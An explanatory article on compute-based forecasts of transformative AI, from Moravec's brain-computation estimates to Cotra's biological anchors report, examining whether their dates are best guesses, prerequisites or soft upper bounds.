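# Do compute-based forecasts of transformative AI give a latest likely date or a best guess?

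## What a compute-based forecast calculates and three ways to read its date

A compute-based forecast of transformative AI estimates when it might arrive by comparing how much computation a developer would need to train it with how much a developer could afford in a given year. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Some authors instead forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The roboticist Hans Moravec published an early compute-based forecast in 1988. The best-known one is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who put the median date at about 2050.

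People who accept the arithmetic still disagree about what the date means. Some read it as a best guess, as likely to be too late as too early. Others read it as a latest likely date, because by then somebody could afford a very expensive way of building TAI, and somebody may well have found a cheaper way first.

### Training, FLOP and effective compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on examples and adjusting the parameters after each batch so that its next answers are a little closer to the right ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a lay summary of Cotra's report, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes training as a brute-force and expensive alternative to programming. Developers don't have to know the step-by-step instructions for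 a task, but they have to pay for millions of tries, and each try costs more as the network grows or the task gets longer.

That compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s needs about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand such machines need under two weeks. Forecasters usually compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is two OOMs above 10^24. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, noted in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report that Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The institute's estimate for Grok 4, a later model from Elon Musk's xAI, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

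Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by this gain since some base year. If 2026 methods needed a tenth of the computation that 2020 methods needed, a 2026 run of 10^25 physical FLOP would count as 10^26 effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

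### Two lines that cross

One line in the forecast is the compute requirement, the total FLOP needed to train TAI with the methods of a stated year. Nobody has trained TAI, so this number has to be estimated, and Moravec and Cotra both used biological anchors, quantities such as the computation a human brain performs. Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's framework in a later report for Open Philanthropy, defines the requirement more exactly with a thought experiment about AGI. He imagines giving the experts of 2020 a huge quantity of computation and roughly two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. The requirement is the quantity with which they would succeed. So even on this definition, having the hardware doesn't produce the system immediately.

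The other line is the compute a developer could afford for one training run, which is the run's budget multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. It rises as companies spend more and as chips deliver more FLOP per dollar. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress lowers the requirement. As Karnofsky explains, Cotra dates TAI to the point when AI labs can first afford the training.

Suppose that in 2020 a developer can afford 10^24 FLOP and that TAI would take 10^34 with that year's methods, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. If higher spending and cheaper chips together raise the affordable amount by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and better methods lower the requirement by 0.2, the gap closes by half an order of magnitude a year.

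| Year | Affordable physical FLOP | FLOP required with that year's methods | Affordable effective FLOP, in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^24 | 10^34 | 10^24 |
| 2030 | 10^27 | 10^32 | 10^29 |
| 2032 | 10^27.6 | 10^31.6 | 10^30 |
| 2040 | 10^30 | 10^30 | 10^34 |

The lines cross in 2040, at 10^30 physical FLOP. The last column shows an equivalent calculation that counts algorithmic progress as growth in the buyer's compute and keeps the requirement fixed at 10^34. It also gives 2040. A forecaster can use either method, but combining them would count the progress twice.

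Now suppose another route to TAI needs less compute, only 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. Its gap is six orders of magnitude, so it comes within reach in 2032, when the first route is still four orders of magnitude beyond reach. The forecaster who wrote down 2040 was right about the first route, but TAI could arrive sooner by the second.

Or suppose the assumed route cannot work, perhaps because a network of the planned design stops improving well short of TAI, however much anyone spends on it. Then there is no compute requirement to plot, and the calculation gives no date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to Cotra's forecast on roughly these grounds.

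### Three readings of 2040

On the **prerequisite** reading, TAI will not come much before 2040 because it needs this much computation however people build it, and having the computation removes only one obstacle. Karnofsky lists others that buying chips doesn't remove. A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter. The last of these could turn out to be prohibitively hard for tasks like scientific research.

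On the **central estimate** reading, TAI is about as likely to come before 2040 as after. Someone who thinks the compute calculation is incomplete can still accept this reading if they think the omitted reasons for delay are about as strong as the omitted reasons for an earlier arrival. Cotra read her own median this way, with some hesitation.

On the **soft upper bound** reading, TAI will probably not come after 2040, the year when it becomes feasible to apply known methods at enormous scale with few new ideas. TAI should arrive around then if this brute-force approach works, or sooner if somebody finds a better one. Epoch AI suggested in its 2022 summary that the date for training a single giant model could serve as a "soft upper bound" on the date for TAI by any means.

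The disagreement is about whether 10^34 FLOP is necessary or sufficient for TAI. In the toy example, 2040 is the earliest date if it is necessary and the latest date if it is sufficient. The two beliefs are compatible, and someone who held both could predict the year almost exactly. But the evidence for them is different. The 2032 route, which needs less compute, would show that 10^34 FLOP isn't necessary but would not affect the upper bound. If a design stalled, 2040 would no longer be a latest date, though 10^34 FLOP might still be necessary.

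Some evidence suggests that forecasters use the prerequisite reading. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, estimated several inputs to Cotra's model and also gave their own overall dates for TAI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their overall dates were later than those the model produces from their inputs. We would expect this gap if participants thought other obstacles would remain once the compute was affordable. But it could also arise if they answered the questions separately and never reconciled them, so the evidence is modest.

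### A ceiling on compute is not yet a ceiling on the date

A hard upper bound is a value that the true one cannot exceed, or that the forecaster is almost certain it will not exceed. A soft upper bound is one that the true value will probably not exceed. Matthew Barnett gives separate figures for the bound and the best guess in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), where he derives compute requirements from measured trends in language models rather than from biology. He calls 10^40 FLOP a reasonable hard upper bound for training TAI with 2022 algorithms, and his central estimate is 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. "Hard" here expresses his confidence in the bound, since he has not proved that 10^40 FLOP would be enough.

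All of these are bounds on compute. To get a date, one also has to forecast how fast affordable compute will grow and how fast methods will improve. An error in either forecast can make the ceiling on the date wrong even when the ceiling on compute is correct. If the toy requirement stays at 10^34 but the gap closes at half the assumed speed, the crossing moves from 2040 to 2060. If all growth stops permanently in 2035, perhaps because of a war or because investors lose patience, effective compute stays at 10^31.5 and never reaches the requirement.

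Recent growth has been much faster than in the toy example. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar by 49% a year, which together account for roughly all of that growth. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress adds a further factor of ten a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The combined rate is 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, which would close a gap of ten orders in about six years instead of twenty. It would take ten years at the bottom of Ho's interval and about four at the top. With the requirement held fixed, uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone therefore moves the date by about six years.

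These rates shouldn't be extended very far, because six years of 3.5-fold annual growth would multiply the cost of a training run by about 1,800, and budgets are limited. Cotra therefore capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Algorithmic progress is also hard to extrapolate, because the gain from a new method may depend on the size of the run. Ho cites an experiment comparing the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern is general, the two trends are not independent, because a developer who can't afford bigger runs also gains less from better methods. But the experiment was done at small scales, and Ho is wary of extrapolating the result over another five orders of magnitude.

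### When a whole distribution is the bound

A careful forecaster would spread her probability over a range of compute requirements, not put it all on 10^34 FLOP. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that the brute-force route needs at most 10^29 FLOP, a 50% chance that it needs at most 10^34, and an 80% chance that it needs at most 10^39. The remaining 20% covers higher requirements and the possibility that the route never works. At the toy example's pace, the route then has a 20% chance of being affordable by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2050.

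In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra explains that her model estimates the chance that some project could get enough computation to train a transformative model with contemporary methods if current trends continue, which is different from the chance of TAI. On the upper-bound reading, each figure is a minimum, so the chance of TAI is at least 20% by 2030, at least 50% by 2040 and at least 80% by 2050. On the prerequisite reading, the same figures are maximums. On the central-estimate reading, each figure is approximately the chance of TAI by that date.

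Let F(y) be the chance that the route is affordable by year y, and P(y) the chance that TAI exists by then. The distribution is an upper bound on the date if P(y) ≥ F(y) for every year y, because a higher probability by each year means an earlier arrival. The forecaster's own curve gives a 50% chance that the route won't be affordable by 2040, so the bound alone implies only that TAI by 2040 has at least a 50% chance. To say that TAI will *probably* have come by 2040, she has to add some probability for cheaper routes.

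Suppose TAI follows whenever the brute-force route is affordable, and there is a 50% chance of that by 2040. Suppose there is also a separate 30% chance that somebody finds a cheaper route by then. The chance of TAI by 2040 is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%. Karnofsky writes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that on most topics, when he says he would be mildly surprised if something didn't happen, he means it has a chance of about 60 to 65%. By that standard, it would be only mildly surprising if TAI had not arrived by 2040, so the date is a very soft bound.

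Suppose instead that there are no cheaper routes, and that affordable compute leads to TAI by 2040 only 70% of the time because a lack of data or a missing idea delays it in the other cases. The chance then falls to 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, and 2040 looks like the date when a prerequisite is met. With both adjustments, still treated as independent, the chance is about 55%, which makes 2040 close to a central estimate. All three readings use the same compute curve and differ only in the weight given to cheaper routes and other obstacles, and the curve contains no information about either.

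A forecaster who thinks her distribution is a bound can also turn it into a best guess by shifting the whole distribution. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) treats its compute requirements as a soft upper bound, because somebody may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than training large models to emulate people. It therefore shrinks the distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, by multiplying distances from that point on a logarithmic scale by 5/7. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35. The possibility of a more efficient method is a reason to shift the distribution down, but the choice of 5/7 looks like a judgement call.

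### Why the reading matters

Suppose one person expects TAI around 2070 and another expects it around 2030, and both then see the figure 2040. If 2040 is a soft upper bound, the first should move her forecast earlier and the second has no reason to change his. If 2040 is when a prerequisite is met, the second should move his forecast later and the first can keep hers. If 2040 is a central estimate, both should move towards it. Karnofsky applies this reasoning in his reply to Yudkowsky, saying that somebody who expects TAI soon, for reasons unrelated to biological anchors, will find no positive argument in Cotra's report for changing their mind.

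## 1988–2006: Dates drawn from the computing power of brains and evolution

Moravec's forecasts grew out of a practical problem with robot vision. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the mainframe he used in the early 1970s was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time, so it had to be even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, nobody could date human-level AI from a chart of computer speeds, but Moravec thought such a chart could help if he knew how much computing a brain does.

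### From the retina to the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood its circuits unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that did similar work, detecting edges and motion in an image. He estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 operations per second to match the retina's results at the same speed. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) equates this with the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time. He then scaled the figure up by a factor of about 10,000, based on the number of neurons, to get 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain.

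Moravec's other estimates were fairly close. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10^12. In the late 1990s he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger, and got 10^14. This hundredfold spread matters less when hardware improves quickly. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold each decade, and at that rate a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by five years.

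The estimate, though, is the computing speed needed to run a program that does what a brain does, not the total FLOP of a training run. It doesn't account for finding that program.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of calculation in 2001. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2023.

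### Did Moravec forecast AI for 2010?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue between the author and a series of forecasters, some of them invented. It opens with Moravec in 1988 predicting "strong AI", roughly what people now call AGI, for about 2010, when he expects supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second. This imagined Moravec admits that his figures may be off by an order of magnitude, but says that even two such errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky credits Moravec's hardware forecast, and says supercomputers reached the required speed in 2008. Human-level AI had still not arrived by 2017, seven years after the predicted date. Yudkowsky argues that the date also depended on how much people knew about cognition and how far that knowledge reduces the compute needed, and that Moravec had no way to graph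 either one.

The hardware seems to have arrived earlier than Yudkowsky thought. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several supercomputers could already do more than 10^13 operations per second, and that Virginia Tech had just built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, several readers objected that Moravec's forecast for 2010 covered only the hardware. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the passage he took to be the source. In it Moravec writes that a humanlike machine needs 10^13 operations per second and that, if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach this speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030. Christiano thought that Moravec's date for AI's transformative effects was something like "between 2010 and 2030", with broad error bars. The writer Gwern Branwen went further and called the compute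 a prerequisite, since research could only really start once it was available. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, after watching ten years go by.

That reply doesn't fit the wording of the 1988 book very well. A Kirkus review from that year quotes the book's first sentence, in which Moravec says he believes robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", so by 2038. A catalogue description of *Mind Children* gives forty years for human equivalence in machines, or 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, skimmed the book and found roughly the same two dates, forty years for human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer and fifty for machines that surpass people in every important way. None of these passages puts human-level AI at 2010.

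Yudkowsky's reading has some basis. Humanlike computers would become "common" only after the first one appeared, and someone who thinks such a computer requires 10^13 operations per second might expect the first when a supercomputer reaches that speed. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, does argue that AI must wait for cheaper machines, because nobody is likely to use a supercomputer to imitate a person. But he wrote that a decade after *Mind Children*, so Yudkowsky's warning against mixing Moravec's 1988 and 1998 views is partly justified here.

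His forecasts over the years are easier to compare side by side. The 1995 entry comes from Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

| Written | What Moravec expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 operations per second, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | Enough power in a supercomputer, given the effort that goes into weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
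| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | by 2038 |
| 1995 | Robots surpass people in mind and body | about 2045 |
| 1998 | 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 | about 2030 |

The first two dates depended on spending that never happened. After 1988 the dates hardly changed. Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold in the 1990s, but computing costs had also begun to fall faster, so his date for a $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030. In his Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities.

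### What the arrival of the hardware did to each reading

Yudkowsky reads Moravec as predicting AI by about 2010. On that reading, missing the date is not a serious failure if it was a central estimate, because half of all well-judged medians turn out to be too early. The seven-year margin is harder to excuse. The miss is worse if the date was a soft upper bound, because Moravec would then have been claiming that AI would probably arrive by then.

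Gwern interprets 2010 as the date by which a prerequisite for AI, the hardware, would exist. On this reading the forecast did not fail, because the hardware arrived, AI did not arrive before it, and nobody had promised that AI would follow immediately. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a set of interview questions drafted with the help of language models, Gwern (2026) calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and takes Moravec's date for human-level AI to be about 2040, which would leave that forecast unresolved. The wording "within fifty years" or "by 2040" also expresses an upper bound, although people often use such wording for a best guess.

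In the same comments, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the brain's compute is an upper bound on what AI needs if researchers always find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after they have that compute. AI would then match the brain when the hardware does, or sooner if the brain's algorithm isn't the best. But on Yudkowsky's account the world had already passed Moravec's threshold of 10^13 in 2008, and there was still no human-level AI in 2021. So either 10^13 is too low or algorithms don't follow hardware that quickly.

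Counting the computation a brain does while learning raises the ceiling, but not by enough to save it, unless the brain does far more computing than Moravec thought or a child begins with a great deal that a neural network has to learn. Growing up takes about 10^9 seconds, which at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed comes to 10^22 operations. Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took about 250 times as many.

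The price of hardware explains the delay better, at least for a while. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, calculated that running a brain at Moravec's later estimate would cost about $3 an hour. She noted that if this was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started. A $1,000 computer that runs for three years costs about 4 cents an hour before electricity, so Moravec's own condition, a brain's computing power for $1,000, was still a long way off in 2015. But $3 an hour is less than most workers in rich countries earn, so somebody would have had a reason to pay it if hardware had been the only obstacle.

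### Platt's Law

Yudkowsky also saw a pattern in the dates, which he states as Platt's Law: any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of about 2050, matched the law almost exactly. If the law holds, forecasters may be choosing a date that sounds reasonable and then finding a calculation to fit it.

The law goes back to a remark that the science fiction writer Charles Platt made to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted from hardware trends that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive during the next thirty years. He noted Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To be more specific, Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range of 12 to 37 years ahead.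 "During the next thirty years" gives a latest date, but the law treats it as a best guess.

Individual forecasts fit the pattern only loosely. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, Scott Alexander (2022) counts 22 years from forecast to predicted date for Moravec, 22 for Kurzweil and 30 for Vinge. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates are for hardware. The first sentence of *Mind Children* puts Moravec's forecast fifty years ahead instead.

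AI Impacts had collected a larger set of predictions, and Matthew Barnett drew Platt's thirty-year line through a graph of them. In the comments, he said that for a law meant half in jest, it was "pretty much empirically validated". Karnofsky objected that a real trendline would not lie close to Platt's and would have put Cotra's date more than thirty years out. Barnett then fitted a trendline by ordinary least squares, the standard method of drawing a line through scattered points, and conceded that the result didn't look great for the law.

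Least squares fitting counts each point by the square of its distance from the line, so a forecast 200 years from the line counts a hundred times as much as one 20 years from it. Barnett therefore refitted the line without any prediction later than 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary. The new line looked much more like Platt's, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. But the cut-off itself makes the data fit Platt's law better, because it removes long forecasts and removes more of them in recent years. A forecaster in 1960 could look 140 years ahead and stay in the data, while one in 2010 could look only 90 years ahead.

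Alexander separates two weaker claims. The first, that the average forecast date moves back by about a year each year, seems roughly true from 1960 to the present but not obviously true after 1980. The second, that forecasts average about thirty years ahead, is roughly true of the trimmed data, though any set of forecasts has some average. A constant horizon needn't be a mistake. If AI had a steady 2.3% chance of arriving each year and nobody learned anything new, the median forecast would always be thirty years away. This defense is harder for compute-based forecasters to use, because they claim that the gap between available and required computing power is closing.

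Commenters also disagreed about whether this matters. Kokotajlo thought it did, because Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce many different dates, and a habit of predicting AI in thirty years might have influenced which one was chosen. Adam Shimi replied that Yudkowsky's other arguments would hold even if nobody had made that prediction.

Karnofsky replied that "a few decades" has been a good guess for the last few decades. He expected TAI around 2060 and thought Yudkowsky expected it sooner. Either way, somebody in 1988 who said 2010 to 2020 did better than the many people who thought AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. If TAI arrives in 2035, someone who always predicted it in thirty years would have been 15 years too early in 1990, right in 2005 and 15 years too late in 2020. So even if Cotra's median belongs to Platt's series, we can't tell from that whether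 it is too early or too late.

### What missed dates can show about a bound

Until TAI exists, every predicted date that has passed was too early, whatever method produced it. A list of those dates would therefore contain only failures even if the method were good, and it can't include an upper bound that held. Christiano made a related complaint that Yudkowsky's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works", was an overstatement without another method to compare.

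A missed date counts more against a forecast the more confident the forecaster was that AI would arrive by then. If she gave it a 65% chance, she should expect to miss 35% of the time, compared with 50% for a central estimate, so one miss hardly distinguishes the two. If she gave it a 90% chance, she should expect to miss only 10% of the time, so one miss is strong evidence against her forecast. Several misses would count for more if they were independent, but Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge all relied on the same hardware trend, so their dates are closer to one forecast than to three.

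The early 2000s do give evidence for a narrower claim, that computers as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain were not sufficient for human-level AI with the methods people then had. An upper limit on the computation needed has to include finding the program as well as running it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an unnamed forecaster of about 2006 tries to include the search by counting all the computation that evolution performed, while Cotra's report relies mainly on the computation needed to train a neural network.

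## 2020: Cotra's report and why it called its median a central estimate

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to find a brain-like program through training, a step Moravec left out. She imagines developers training one very large neural network and companies then running many copies of it. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, she said the result would count as transformative if it made the economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

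Cotra released the report as a working draft and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that her numbers were "very much in flux".

### Six guesses at the compute requirement

All six of Cotra's anchors depend on an estimate of the brain's speed, about 10^15 FLOP per second. For four of them, she assumes that a transformative model would need ten times that. The factor of ten balances two judgements. The model could be somewhat less capable than a brain, which might reduce the requirement by an order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than evolved ones.

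Three of these four anchors assume an ordinary neural network of roughly this size. Cotra calculates the cost of training it as

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the computation the network performs per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much material as a person handles in one second. D is the number of data points it needs. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model guessing the next word finds out at once. A program playing StarCraft may have to wait ten minutes for the end of the game, and an animal under natural selection has to live long enough to reproduce.

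D grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra's central fit is D = 1,700 × P^0.8, so a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If F is 10^16 and the horizon, the time each data point takes, is nine hours (about 32,000 seconds), the total is about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. A horizon of 32 seconds would make that total a thousand times smaller, and a horizon of one year would make it a thousand times larger. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She used a whole distribution for each input and got a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, somewhat lower than the 2 × 10^35 calculated here.

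| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, multiplied by about 1,000 because training is less efficient | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Ordinary network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
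| Medium horizon | Ordinary network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Ordinary network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

These are the report's own weights. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, the 2022 summary, has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round.

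Cotra treats the long-horizon anchor as a naive default that errs on the side of caution. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years. But developers might manage with shorter horizons, for example by rewarding steps that people recognise as promising, or by training the network on short pieces of reasoning and then chaining them together. She thinks such methods could plausibly cut training compute by two or three orders of magnitude, so she gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight.

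The lifetime anchor does badly because existing systems learn much more slowly than people. Cotra estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. The genome anchor has a similar problem. If it were right, training a small network to pick up new video games as quickly as a person would have cost only about $2 million, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network. Various groups had tried to build systems that learn to learn, but none of those systems could pick up new games that quickly.

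She also adjusted for the fact that nobody had built TAI yet. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train and cost about $1 million. If that much compute were enough for TAI, some company would presumably have built it already. Cotra therefore gave requirements below 10^23 FLOP a probability of about zero, marked down those between 10^23 and 10^27 by less the higher the requirement, and did not change the rest. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median tenfold. People who expected TAI within about five years complained that the adjustment nearly ruled out their view in advance, and she told Filan that it sort of did.

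The last 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is far too low. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. Starting with the anchors that require the least compute, the weights add up to 35% for the first three, 65% with the medium horizon included, and 80% with the long horizon. The median therefore falls among the medium-horizon estimates, near the 10^34 FLOP of the toy example.

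### When a developer could afford it

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. In her model, both trends level off. Hardware had improved by about twelve orders of magnitude in the previous 75 years, and she guessed that it would improve by half as many in the next 80. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits on algorithmic progress.

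Spending on the largest training run starts at about $1 billion and doubles about every two years until it reaches a cap of 1% of GDP. Cotra based the cap on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government can spend about 0.75% of GDP a year on one project for about four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because TAI would be worth more. She also assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, so the final run gets a fifth of the total, or 1% of one year's GDP.

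A crude calculation shows how these rates produce a date. In 2020 a dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP, on an optimistic estimate. At the assumed rates, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Better algorithms would make that equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020. The medium-horizon median is 7.3 orders of magnitude higher. If falling prices, better algorithms and rising spending each double effective compute every two and a half years, the gap shrinks by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year and closes in about 2045. Cotra's model gives a date several years later, partly because its trends slow down.

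The model uses a single forecast of each of these trends for each year, so the spread in its output comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the requirement. The spread leaves out the possibility that spending will grow or algorithms will improve much faster or slower than forecast, which turned out to matter a good deal.

Cotra tried other inputs during the interview. With no algorithmic progress at all, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and by 2100 from about 80% to 60%. If spending doubled every year, the 2036 figure rose to 25%. She had also tried giving all the anchors equal weight, which left the median about the same but changed the probabilities for the first five or ten years a lot.

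### What the percentages count

The result is a probability of about 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

These figures are values of F(y), the chance that the compute is affordable, not P(y), the chance that TAI exists. Summaries can easily lose this distinction; *Biological Anchors*, for instance, gives the figures simply as chances of "transformative AI". Cotra uses the date the compute becomes affordable as a proxy for TAI's arrival, but she told Filan that there were reasons to expect TAI before that date and reasons to expect it after.

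Besides money, F(y) includes Cotra's belief that some amount of computation in this enormous range would be enough, if developers also had the right data and a few years to experiment. She gives this belief a 90% probability at first and raises it to 97% by 2100, as a rough allowance for breakthroughs. If someone gave the same belief a 10% probability, the model's probability of TAI this century would never exceed 10%.

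Even a milder disagreement can leave no median date to read as a ceiling or a best guess. Cotra gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would work with 2020 methods, but she could see how someone might say one third. With that lower probability, F(y) might not reach 50% before 2100.

### Why Cotra didn't call it a ceiling

Cotra's report gives the argument for reading 2050 as a soft upper bound. The model covers only one path to TAI, training a giant network. She writes that by the time somebody can afford that path, it is plausible that somebody will develop TAI "through that route or any cheaper route". Many specialised systems might together transform the economy before any single model could. Researchers might also find a kind of AI that doesn't build on modern machine learning. So even if her probabilities for the giant network were right for every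 year, the probabilities for TAI should be higher.

This argument assumes that the giant network would work at roughly the estimated cost, that developers would build it soon after they could afford it, and that the other routes have some chance of producing transformative AI first. Cotra is about 90% confident in the first assumption and does not dispute the third, so her doubts are mostly about the second.

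Besides compute, a developer needs data and training environments (the simulated or real settings in which a network practises), and may have to test the system for robustness and satisfy regulators. With long horizons, where one data point might take a subjective year, the network also has to run much faster than a person or training will take too long. Developers can often process many data points in parallel. Cotra thought this would probably work for the anchors that need less compute, but she was unsure about those that need more.

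Cotra also allows for the burden of proof. The claim that the economy will soon grow ten times faster is extraordinary, so a cautious person might forecast a later date even without a particular obstacle in mind.

Cotra was unsure whether her probabilities were underestimates, and settled on treating them as a "rough central estimate", neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive. She admitted that she was mentally lumping together many considerations that a more principled analysis would treat separately.

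Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers remained fairly confident that the probabilities were on the low side. They gave more weight to the anchors that require less compute, and they found the argument that transformative AI could arrive by other routes more convincing. Only the second reason supports reading the median as an upper bound. The first would move the whole distribution earlier, but the new median could still be a best guess.

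Cotra also interpreted the model's probabilities differently depending on the year. She expected the model to overstate the chance of TAI in the very near term, such as by 2025, because a few years is too little time to assemble data and infrastructure. She expected it to understate the chance by a date like 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to TAI by then. The early part of the curve is therefore closer to a forecast of when a prerequisite is met, and the late part is closer to a soft upper bound on the arrival date. Calling the median a central estimate implies that the model switches from overstating the chance to understating it somewhere near 2050.

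### Do the adjustments cancel?

Let d be the chance that obstacles have still prevented TAI by some year, given that the compute is affordable by then, and let c be the chance that another route has produced it. If the two routes are independent, then

P = 1 − (1 − F(1 − d))(1 − c)

P equals F only when c = Fd / (1 − F + Fd). The values of d below are invented, but they fall over time, as Cotra expected.

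| Year | F, from Cotra's model | Assumed d | c needed for exact cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| 2050 | 47% | 30% | 21% |
| 2100 | 78% | 10% | 26% |

The argument does not imply that c is 21% in 2050. The chance of an alternative route depends on what researchers discover, the chance of delay depends on things like data and regulation, and the burden of proof concerns how much the forecaster should trust her own reasoning. There is no reason to expect these three to be the same size.

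But the cancellation doesn't have to be exact for the median to be useful as a central estimate. With d at 30%, the chance of TAI by 2050 is 43% if c is 15%, and 53% if c is 30%. Cotra's curve rises by about one and a half percentage points a year around 2050, so either value of c moves the median by only three or four years. The median would be a comfortable upper bound only with much more confidence in the alternatives. If c is 60%, the chance of TAI by 2050 is 73%.

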